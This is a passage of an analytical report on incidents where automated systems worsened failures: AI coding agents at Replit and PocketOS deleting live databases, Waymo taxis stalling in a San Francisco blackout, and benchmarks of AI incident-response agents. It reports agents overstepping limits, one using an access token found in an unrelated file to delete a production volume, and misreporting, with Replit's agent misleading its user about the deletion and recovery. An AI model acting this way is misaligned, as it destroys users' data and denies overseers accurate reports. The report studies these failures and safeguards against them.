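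SaaStr also accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion. In one message, quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in, as if it had discovered the problem rather than caused it. The message misled him, whether the agent was concealing the deletion or had failed to connect the missing records with its own command.

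Masad promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reports, and Replit began to separate development databases from live ones. It also gave the agent compulsory access to the company's documentation, which addresses the false claim more directly than any limit on permissions could. In the setup Replit now describes, the agent works on a development database and reads live data through a read-only copy, so the same mistaken push would affect test data.

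### PocketOS: a credential mismatch and a deleted disk

Crane's company, PocketOS, sells software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and fleets. A Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates this to Friday, April 24, 2026. Crane described what happened next in a long post the following day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

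| | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Original fault** | A credential mismatch in the staging environment |
| **Agent's reading** | Deleting a storage volume would fix it and would affect only staging |
| **Action** | Took an access token from an unrelated file and deleted a volume that held live data |
| **What it told Crane** | It had guessed, and had broken its rules |
| **Final harm** | Rental firms worked without current records over a weekend; the hosting company later recovered the data |

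A credential mismatch typically means that one part of a system presents a password or key that another part doesn't accept. The usual fix is to correct the key. The agent instead set out to delete a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. For that it needed a token, which programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete disks. The agent sent Railway one request, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

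Railway confirms the main facts. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any authorized program. This makes the agent's action much better established than in the Replit case, but the evidence for how it interpreted the fault still comes from its own explanation.

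In that explanation, the agent admitted that it never checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A Hacker News commenter concluded that they did. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says so outright, but a shared volume would explain how an attempt to delete a staging disk destroyed live data. It would also mean that a token limited to staging might not have prevented the loss.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that Crane's covered a whole account. But he concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest token the easiest to create. He doesn't describe a token that can only change web addresses, which is what Crane thought he had.

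PocketOS is a borderline case under the three-part test. The agent was responding to a fault that it is not known to have caused, and it did far more harm than the fault had. But the fault was a mismatch in a test environment and did not affect the rental firms, so they had no outage until the agent caused one.

### Backups that shared the fate of the data

The deletion also seemed to erase the backups. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, Crane writes, and Railway warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Backups stored this way can help restore a few records corrupted by a program, but not when the whole volume is deleted. The newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

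PocketOS restored that copy, which was missing every booking from the previous three months. When people arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars, the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up during those three months had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

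The data still existed throughout. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab writes that the agent's request went through an old route that also deleted the entries for the ordinary backups, "making the backups look unavailable" in the dashboard. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message that Tom's Hardware reproduces.

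PocketOS also had bad information about recovery, but it came from a dashboard and a slow answer rather than from an agent. Restoring a three-month-old copy was reasonable given what Crane could see. If he had known on Friday evening that a recent copy existed, he could have told the rental firms to expect it, and Railway might have restored it before much of Saturday's manual work was done.

Crane had been waiting 30 hours for Railway's answer when he wrote his post. Many retellings have since given 30 hours as the length of the outage. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports a "30-hour outage" and "significant data loss". But when Crane wrote, his customers were already working again with the old data, and the missing months of data were restored later. So the service was probably completely down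 for less than 30 hours, the records were incomplete for longer, and the data loss was temporary.

PocketOS was also fortunate in how the agent deleted its data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had erased tables from inside a database asked for the same recovery. The customer was told that the two situations were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, which Railway takes snapshots to guard against. Replit's agent had worked from inside the database. If Crane's had done the same, the offsite copies might not have been enough to recover his data.

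Others have lost data permanently. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a newer Anthropic model, mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) takes its headline from the agent's report: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The agent seems to have been right about how bad the damage was.

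### What an agent's "confession" is worth

Lemkin and Crane each asked their agent for an explanation and published it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when asked to score its behavior, gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. Crane's agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

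An agent's explanation of why it deleted a database is weak evidence, because a language model generates that explanation the way it generates any other reply. If the session is still open, the model can draw on the commands it ran, the errors it received and any reasoning it wrote down at the time. But it has no record of the computation that led it to choose one command over another. It can still produce an abject apology with reasons, because that is a plausible reply to a furious user who asks why it destroyed a database.

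The texts give reasons for doubt. Lemkin had asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze", and its answer, as LatestLY quotes it, repeats this almost word for word. The agent also said it had destroyed "months of work" on a project that was nine days old, although the contacts may have taken longer to collect. It was also wrong about the rollback, which was far easier to check than its own motives.

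Crane's agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands". Git is a tool that tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command, so the breach of that rule is less clear-cut than the agent's confession suggests. The rule's purpose still plainly covers what the agent did, and Crane says his project had safety rules of its own.

Some commenters on Hacker News defended such explanations. One argued that they match independent analysis more often than chance. Another pointed out that people also invent reasons, citing Roger Sperry's experiments on patients who had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres, and suggested using an agent's account as a guide to what probably triggered the behavior, which seems sensible. A third proposed testing an explanation by putting the same model in a fake environment until it repeats the mistake, then changing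 the supposed cause to see whether the mistake becomes rarer. Until somebody does this, the explanations that the agents "panicked" or "guessed" are hypotheses.

Other parts of the confessions have outside support. Railway confirms the token and the deletion, and Masad confirms that Replit's agent deleted live data. No outside source confirms the empty queries, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details of Crane's story for the same reason. This makes the original fault hard to establish, because the agent's account may be the only evidence of it.

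### How much the design explains

Many Hacker News commenters blamed Crane, saying he had left a powerful token where an agent could read it, had no recent backup outside Railway, and blamed everyone else in his post. Crane replied in the thread that PocketOS had followed Cursor's rules, thought it had protected its keys, and trusted the backups of a widely used hosting company. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, puts the responsibility on tools. He writes for Prisma, a database software company, and his remedy is a new version of Prisma's software with no reset command.

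The critics are largely right about the size of the loss. With better safeguards, the agents would have made the same mistakes, but hardly anyone outside the companies would have noticed. Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, but it carried out deletion requests from programs at once. It has since extended the delay to those requests, so Crane could undo the same deletion today. A recent backup with a different company would also have limited the damage to a few hours' bookings. At Replit, a separate development database would have kept the push away from live data.

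Written rules were much less effective. Lemkin's eleven warnings failed, and so did the rules in Cursor and in Crane's project. In a later post, quoted by a Hacker News user, Crane said the agent was in Cursor's plan mode, which is supposed to prevent changes until the user approves them. At least one commenter didn't believe him. If Crane is right, a safeguard that Cursor advertised also failed.

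But design doesn't explain why the agent deleted anything. A credential mismatch is no reason to destroy a disk, and Crane's token had done no harm until the agent went looking for it. The commenters who say that Crane "gave" the agent access to production overlook that it found a credential nobody had given it for the job. At Amazon, by contrast, Kiro reportedly inherited its permissions from an engineer.

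In practice, an agent can use any secret it can read. One Hacker News user tested this by asking Claude Code to find its own access key. The agent found it in a couple of minutes because it knew what such keys look like and searched for the pattern. A company that leaves tokens in ordinary files should assume its agents can use them.

Crane wants services to require confirmation before they delete anything, for example by making the user type the volume's name. Critics replied that an agent trying to delete a volume would simply supply the name. Crane's post had already addressed this by asking for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. Another commenter had built a system that answers a dangerous request with a list of what it would delete and a code to confirm the deletion. An agent could send the code back without reading the list. Still, if Crane's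 agent believed it was deleting a staging disk, a list naming the production database would have shown it the mistake, while a plain "are you sure?" would not.

The argument that poor design was to blame is weakest on the agent's false report about recovery. Replit's backups worked, but they didn't help Lemkin while he believed the agent. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes saved states that include connected databases, and one of these was evidently available when he needed it.

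## Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Hundreds of driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, were on the streets. Many stopped, some in the middle of junctions, and waited for a remote worker to confirm that they could go. The cars did harm by staying still, whereas the agents at Replit and PocketOS did harm by acting rashly.

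The case is unusually well measured because the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless taxi services, asked for numbers. Waymo (2026) answered the CPUC's questions about the blackout in a filing on January 30. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gave the city's answer two weeks later, on behalf of its transport, police, fire and emergency departments.

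### Asking before crossing

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In some cases, a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly. In CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026) of a January conference, Jack Stoddard, a lawyer for Waymo, explained that the company had set up these checks early in its deployment, that it had deliberately biased the cars toward asking, and that the approach had worked in smaller outages.

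It also worked for the first few hours of this one. The two filings give the following sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:18 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down |
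| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo doesn't explain why the requests surged at five. The sun sets at about that time in late December, and the traffic was probably getting worse, but both explanations are guesses.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It attributes the stops to a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog and added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. The company says it paused the service as the outage persisted and officials urged people to stay off the roads. Mayor Daniel Lurie described a less voluntary decision. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, he said he had phoned the company's chief,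 Tekedra Mawakana, and asked her to "get the cars off the road immediately".

### What the numbers count

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which, by the CPUC's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakenly reported these stops as "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority made the same mistake in its summary of a city hearing.

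More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to move the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times, and that first responders had moved cars twice. The city's records show that first responders did so at least four times.

Waymo argues that the total exaggerates its effect on traffic. Some cars stopped because they were stuck behind other vehicles or held up by erratic drivers, not because of dark signals, and some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way. These points are fair, but the figures may also understate how serious some obstructions were. The total counts a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour stop, and the 96 percent describes how the stops ended, not how long they lasted. Waymo gave the CPUC more detail in confidence, so the city cannot see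 how long each car stood still or whether it was near a hospital or fire station.

The city used people's reports to identify 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It merged repeated calls about the same incident and left out complaints that gave no location. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven, a stopped Waymo had blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures a serious undercount because its staff prioritized running the service over filling in reports.

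### One ambulance and two fires

The fire department's records contain three incidents in which a Waymo got in the way of an emergency crew.

The first was at the burning substation, where firefighters arrived at 2:20 p.m., two minutes after the dispatch, and found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to leave their assigned jobs to move it and make room for the units behind them. The backlog of requests cannot explain this incident, which happened more than two hours before the backlog formed. SFMTA doesn't say how long the delay lasted, and nothing indicates that it prolonged the blackout.

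At 5:14 p.m. dispatchers sent an ambulance toward Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to ask for the car to be moved, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The city has not disclosed the patient's condition.

The third incident began at 5:32 p.m. with a building fire near Grant Avenue. One crew got there within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked another crew on its way there. The city had already sent driverless car companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

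Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to that hotline, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. They spent most of this time on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The same dispatchers also answer 911 calls, and that day they received about 40 percent more of them than usual.

Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on June 8, 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency center. They called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

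### Separating the cars from the blackout

SFMTA cautions that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. A blackout jams traffic and strands people in elevators with or without driverless cars. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with a daily average of 507, and most of the extra 911 calls were unrelated to Waymo. Waymo says the size of the outage and the number of dark signals were the main causes of the gridlock, and the city's filing does not contradict this.

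The case still meets the three-part test. The substation would have caught fire without Waymo, and the cars were responding to the dark signals that followed. For the third part, extra harm, the ambulance is much better evidence than the traffic as a whole, because a particular car stood in its path and staff recorded the times. The right comparison is with what would have happened if that car had not been there.

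Waymo is arguably not to blame for the general congestion, because its passengers would otherwise have taken taxis with human drivers, who would have sat in the same jam. This argument is weaker for the ambulance, because a human driver who hears a siren can usually pull aside or follow a firefighter's instructions. San Francisco's firefighters try hand signals on driverless cars too. If those fail, they speak to the company through the car's microphone, and if a remote worker cannot move the car, the firefighters may have to move it themselves.

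The confirmation checks may also have prevented some harm. According to KQED, Waymo told the city that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident. Any crashes the checks prevented belong in the comparison, but no public figures show how many there were.

### Why the remote desk fell behind

A help desk can serve a large fleet with a small staff because cars normally need help at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 cars share a desk of 20 people and all need help at once. If each question takes 30 seconds to answer, the desk can answer 40 a minute.

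| Invented example | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| How often a moving car asks | Once an hour | Every 10 minutes |
| Questions per minute if all 800 cars are moving | 13 | 80 |
| Answers per minute, at most | 40 | 40 |
| Typical time from question to answer | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Cars standing still at any moment | About 7 | About 400 |

In the blackout, the cars' questions have a common cause, so they arrive twice as fast as the desk can answer them, and cars begin to queue. On an ordinary day, the desk has three times the capacity it needs, and 40 questions would almost never arrive in one minute by chance, so a manager might reasonably think the desk was overstaffed.

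The queue stops growing when half the fleet is in it. A waiting car sends no more requests, unlike the clients in the AWS outage, which kept repeating theirs. The 400 cars still moving send 40 requests a minute, which is the most the desk can answer. Each car then alternates between driving for ten minutes and waiting for ten. Every stop ends with the car continuing by itself, so a company could truthfully report that nearly all stops ended without a retrieval while half its fleet was stationary.

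Either doubling the staff or halving the number of questions would reduce the number of stationary cars from 400 to a few dozen. But finding 20 trained people on a Saturday evening takes time, whereas a company can send the whole fleet an instruction at once.

The example leaves out traffic. A real car waiting at a junction can trap the vehicles behind it, including other Waymos, which may then need help too. Waymo's actual queue also cannot be reconstructed, because the company has not published how many requests arrived per minute or how many people were on duty. KQED reports that in March 2026 Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. At the same hearing, Chinmay Jain, a product director, said that Waymo analyzes demand and can add operators accordingly, but on December 20 it evidently did not add them fast enough.

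### Backups that the blackout also weakened

The city and Waymo had other ways to clear a car when the remote desk was slow, but the blackout had weakened those too. City staff could call the hotline, but according to SFCTA, Waymo said that the surge in requests from cars had delayed answers on the hotline too. Waymo could send people to fetch a car, but they had to get through the same traffic. It could order cars back to its depots, but some of its facilities had no power. The last resort was for a firefighter or police officer to clear it, but the fire department was getting 58 percent more calls than usual.

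On a normal day, the hotline, the tow trucks and the fire department look like independent safeguards. A car stalled by a flat tire, for example, doesn't impair any of them. The blackout increased demand for all of them at once and slowed some of them. Such hidden links are an example of Perrow's interactive complexity.

There is very little evidence that mobile network failures contributed to the stoppage by cutting cars off from remote workers. Ground News' *Waymo Execs Testify at San Francisco City Hall*, an aggregator's summary, attributes the dark traffic signals to "power and 5G failures", but not the stopped cars. Neither Waymo's answer about the blackout nor the city's filing mentions a mobile network failure as a cause. Waymo's explanation also implies that most of the connections worked, because requests that never arrived could not have formed a backlog. Some cars may have lost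 contact, but the published evidence points to a shortage of people to answer requests.

A larger disaster could knock out communications as well as power, and SFMTA expects such "widespread power and communications outages" in the future. A car that could not reach the remote desk would wait indefinitely if its only rule were to wait for an answer, and adding staff would not help.

### When stopping is unsafe

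When a single self-driving car on a quiet street cannot determine how to proceed, stopping is usually safest. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, and other drivers can go around it. Stopping is less safe when the car is in the middle of a junction, when hundreds of cars stop at the same time, or when an ambulance is behind them.

Waiting for confirmation also shifts risk to other people. It protected the passengers and anyone crossing the junction, but put the person who needed the ambulance at greater risk with no benefit to them. A car that responds only to the junction in front of it cannot weigh these risks against each other, and each request for confirmation can be reasonable even if the fleet's requests together bring traffic to a halt.

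By Bainbridge's standard, a car parked at the curb can wait while a person works out what is wrong, but a car blocking Grant Avenue needs something safe to do before a person answers. When Waymo suspended service, it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Pulling over is better than stopping in the road, but it is harder once the streets are full. Reports peaked after the suspension, which shows that suspending service did not immediately get the cars out of the way.

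### Telling the whole fleet

Waymo's main fix is to tell its cars about a blackout so that they don't treat each dark signal as a separate problem. Its staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars there send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo told the CPUC in January that both measures were in place.

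The fix targets the right part of the problem because it reduces the number of requests before a queue can form. The alert alone would have gained less than an hour on December 20, since requests surged at about 5 p.m. and Waymo suspended service at 5:55. Marking the region could have helped much earlier. Waymo had detected dark traffic signals by noon and lost power at its own facilities by about 3 p.m., so it had good reason to suspect a large outage two hours before the queue formed.

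If the checks ever caught dangerous decisions, cars that request fewer checks will make more of those decisions unaided. Waymo says it is refining the checks to suit its current scale, and that its cars recognized dark signals confidently in most cases. It has not published how often a remote worker told a car not to go, which would be the best measure of how useful the checks were.

Waymo told the city's supervisors in March that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff further and begun to sort problems by urgency. It would not say how many people it had added. The emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" messages directly, so that its cars would keep out of emergency zones. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing.

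### What regulators have done

The CPUC had opened its rulemaking on driverless passenger services in August 2025. At the January conference, Stoddard said that the number of stopped vehicles was confidential, and the judge asked, "How?" Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports skeptical chuckles from the audience. Three weeks later, Waymo voluntarily released the figures but maintained that such data are confidential. It also argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the rulemaking should address.

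The city wanted the opposite, and asked the CPUC to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to make each company write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and based on how its cars have performed in real emergencies. Companies would have to consult local agencies, disclose how often, where and for how long their cars stop, rehearse the plan with the city, and update it as they expand. San Francisco is mainly concerned about a future with more driverless cars or a worse disaster. After an earthquake, stopped cars could block evacuation routes while broken gas lines start fires.

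So far the CPUC has not adopted such a requirement. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated September 4, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, the disclosure of operating areas, airports and new types of vehicle, but not blackouts or emergency plans. The earliest possible vote on it is October 8. The proposal would leave the rulemaking open, so the city's request could still come up later.

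CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into new areas of Northern and Southern California on August 14. San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the San Francisco blackout and the risk that stopped cars would block its buses and trolleys. CPUC staff ruled that the objection was outside their review and that safe operation on the road is the DMV's responsibility. They asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions and accepted its description of its response teams and procedures. SFMTA had warned that companies cooperate best with cities while a permit decision is pending, and this decision has now been made.

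The DMV has gone further with rules adopted in April 2026, which require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also order cars out of an emergency zone electronically, and KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that the cars must leave within two minutes.

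The 30-second rule would have spared dispatchers most of their time on hold, but it might not have helped the ambulance. Staff had apparently got through at 5:28, since they asked for the car's removal, but 27 minutes later they were still asking when a team would come. The two-minute rule addresses that delay more directly, though a company may be unable to obey it in gridlock. Another proposal, state bill SB 1246, would set standards for remote operators and for local technicians who can attend to a stopped car. It was awaiting action in the State Assembly in August, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026).

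### Later emergencies

Waymo's cars have since got stuck in other emergencies, but none of the following was a blackout, so they don't show whether the new instructions for dark signals work. On July 4, 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of cars near the Presidio, a park in the north of the city. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling cars ran out of power and blocked traffic for hours. An instruction about traffic lights would not have kept their batteries from running down.

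On November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through the water. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo said it had tracked the approaching storm and reduced its fleet in advance. At least one car still blocked a flooded junction. Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m.

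*Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storms, with no date for resuming, and that the mayor thanked the company for the decision. In the blackout, Waymo had kept taking passengers for almost six hours after the first signals went dark. Withdrawing early keeps the cars out of the way and adds no work for the remote desk, but passengers lose the service just when other transport may be failing too. It also requires a forecast, and there was none for the substation fire.

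## AI agents on call: laboratory tests and first deployments

The agents at Replit and PocketOS ran into an error while doing something else, but other agents are used specifically to handle outages. A software company's "on call" engineer answers alarms at any hour, works out what has broken and gets the service running again. Some companies now give part of this work to AI. Researchers have built tests for this work, either from old incident reports or by breaking a system on purpose. The researchers know the original fault in advance, which in real outages is often the hardest fact to establish.

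### Wrong causes that scored well

For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause or the repair and had a language model summarize the rest. They then asked eight models to work out what caused each incident and how to fix it, using only the title and summary.

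Researchers usually grade such answers by comparing them with what the company's engineers wrote. One measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning. By this measure, the causes that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed scored between 80 and 82 out of 100 for all five services. But when Tran and colleagues checked 125 of its answers by hand, only 34 were right. The three models they checked this way got 26.4 percent of causes and 25.9 percent of repairs right, and most of the right answers lacked detail.

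In July 2022, a configuration change in a load balancer prevented Google's customers from attaching files to support requests for five and a half hours. A model's diagnosis was a problem with the upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". Its proposed repair was to identify the root cause and implement a fix.

Both answers scored well. Tran and colleagues explain that engineers often describe a cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the visible problem and B is its cause. The summary already contains A, so a model can repeat it, guess at B and still match much of the engineer's description. An engineer who read such an answer during an outage might learn nothing accurate beyond what they already knew.

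The models declined to guess in only 16 of their 276 wrong answers about causes and 6 of their 278 wrong answers about repairs. Cursor's support agent also made the mistake of guessing when it had equally little information.

The test is harsh because the models saw no logs and could not investigate. An engineer who had only the summary would often guess wrong too, but Tran and colleagues tested no engineers. The three models they checked by hand were also old or small by October 2026. The results are better evidence of what a model does without enough information than of how well a current agent can diagnose a system it can inspect.

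### Repairing a live system

The benchmark *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets agents inspect and change a running system. It sets up a working application, such as a small social network or a hotel booking site, on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, stops and restarts programs across many machines. It then sends the application requests from simulated customers and introduces a fault. The agent can read logs and measurements and issue commands. It submits a written diagnosis, then tries to repair the system.

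There are 90 problems. A language model grades each diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of a sample of 100 diagnoses. Programs check whether the repair worked. In half of the tests, the researchers also added "noise", brief disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and clear up by themselves.

The agents were Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and STRATUS, a research system built to handle outages. Each attempted every problem three times in each condition. The table gives the figure without noise first, then the figure with noise.

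| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores are probably out of date. How the agents failed is more informative.

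All of them tended to blame the first plausible oddity they found. In one problem, the part of an online shop that customers see was missing a setting. STRATUS noticed that a different program had little memory and blamed that, while Claude Code blamed the system that records requests. Neither agent inspected the broken part in any run. In another problem, somebody had set the wrong password on a database, and the programs that needed the database crashed. The agents often blamed a shortage of memory, although they had seen that the network connection worked and only the login failed. In one run, the agent mentioned the password command several times and still blamed memory.

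The operators at Three Mile Island had also fitted new evidence into a theory they already held. Clark and colleagues write that a human engineer would pursue several hypotheses at once, but they report no results from human engineers on the same problems.

The agents also had trouble when the fault lay outside the application. In one problem, a failing disk returned errors whenever programs tried to read certain files. The agents did not identify the disk as the cause in any of nine runs without noise. They blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or software that should have handled the errors better.

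Metastable failures, which continue after their trigger is gone, were difficult too. Clark and colleagues produced one by setting the booking site to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. They then sent it 3,000 requests a second and briefly strained its processors. Each of their metastable problems combines a bad setting with a shortage of capacity. The agents usually found the setting, but none recognized that it interacted with the shortage. Some still restored the system by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs, which cleared the accumulated retries.

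In a related problem, programs were spending too much time clearing memory. One agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two programs and concluded that a network rule was slowing the traffic. It proposed repairs for this rule, which did not exist.

In runs without noise, Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right 60.8 percent of the time on problems taken from earlier benchmarks, but 28.2 percent of the time on the 13 problems with kinds of failure those benchmarks lacked. Codex's success rate fell from 57.8 to 15.4 percent. Thirteen problems are too few for precise estimates, but the drop is large. The incidents involving AWS's lease manager and Microsoft's frozen servers suggest that such failures matter in practice.

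### Repairs that worked without a correct diagnosis

In runs without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 still repaired the system 61.5 percent of the time when it had submitted a wrong diagnosis. Across all agents and conditions, this rate ranged from 22 to 62 percent. Sometimes an agent recognized a symptom and applied a remedy that happened to work. In other runs, it saw that the problem persisted, formed a new theory and tried again.

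Attempting a repair before knowing the cause of an outage can be reasonable, because restoring service is more urgent than explaining the failure. Engineers often do this by restarting a program or reversing a recent change. But each further attempt changes a system that is already failing. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.9 after a correct one.

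It is unknown whether those extra attempts did any harm. SREGym counts a repair as successful only if the fault is gone and the system is healthy, so an agent fails whether it changes nothing or breaks a part that was working. Clark and colleagues don't report these outcomes separately, so a success rate of 75 percent doesn't show how much damage, if any, the agent did in the remaining runs.

Researchers can measure amplification directly only in a laboratory. A benchmark can introduce the same fault with and without an agent, then compare the failed requests, lost data and recovery time. Repeated runs could average out chance differences.

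The published details offer only hints about how the agents might cause harm. Agents issued about 19 to 28 read-only commands on average before their first change. The command Claude Code and Codex used most often to make changes was one that restarts programs. Restarting usually does little harm, but it can prolong the outage if the service is overloaded. An agent that had wrongly blamed memory would raise the memory limit, which did not help with the fault and left an unnecessary change for someone to find later.

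A high success rate can also be misleading if the test is too easy to pass. According to Clark and colleagues, a simple loop that keeps restarting programs can pass 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, by clearing the alarm without fixing the defect. They also criticize MicroRemed, another test of live repair, for creating all its faults with a tool that disrupts healthy systems. The only real fix is then to switch off that tool, which is not useful practice for an outage.

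### How STRATUS undoes a bad repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed STRATUS to keep an agent from leaving a system worse than it found it. They call the risk of "making things worse" a main barrier to letting agents repair important systems. Some of them later built SREGym.

To decide whether a repair has helped, STRATUS needs a number for how bad things are. It uses

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

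where the weights *w* are positive. If the whole system is down, severity is infinite. A repair then proceeds as follows:

1. A detection agent notices the failure, and a diagnosis agent looks for its location and cause. Neither may change anything.
2. A mitigation agent plans a repair. It takes a lock, so that no other agent in STRATUS can change the system at the same time, and records the system's present state.
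3. It carries out the plan, which may contain at most 20 commands. Where possible, it first simulates a command to catch errors. STRATUS saves what each command changed on a stack, with the latest change on top.
4. STRATUS measures severity again. If the system is running and severity is no higher than before, the changes stay.
5. Otherwise, an undo agent works down the stack and reverses the changes, starting with the latest. The mitigation agent can then try another plan.

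Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a system at severity 15. The agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again, and severity climbs to 24 and then 30. STRATUS rejects the repair and restores the earlier state, so severity returns to 15.

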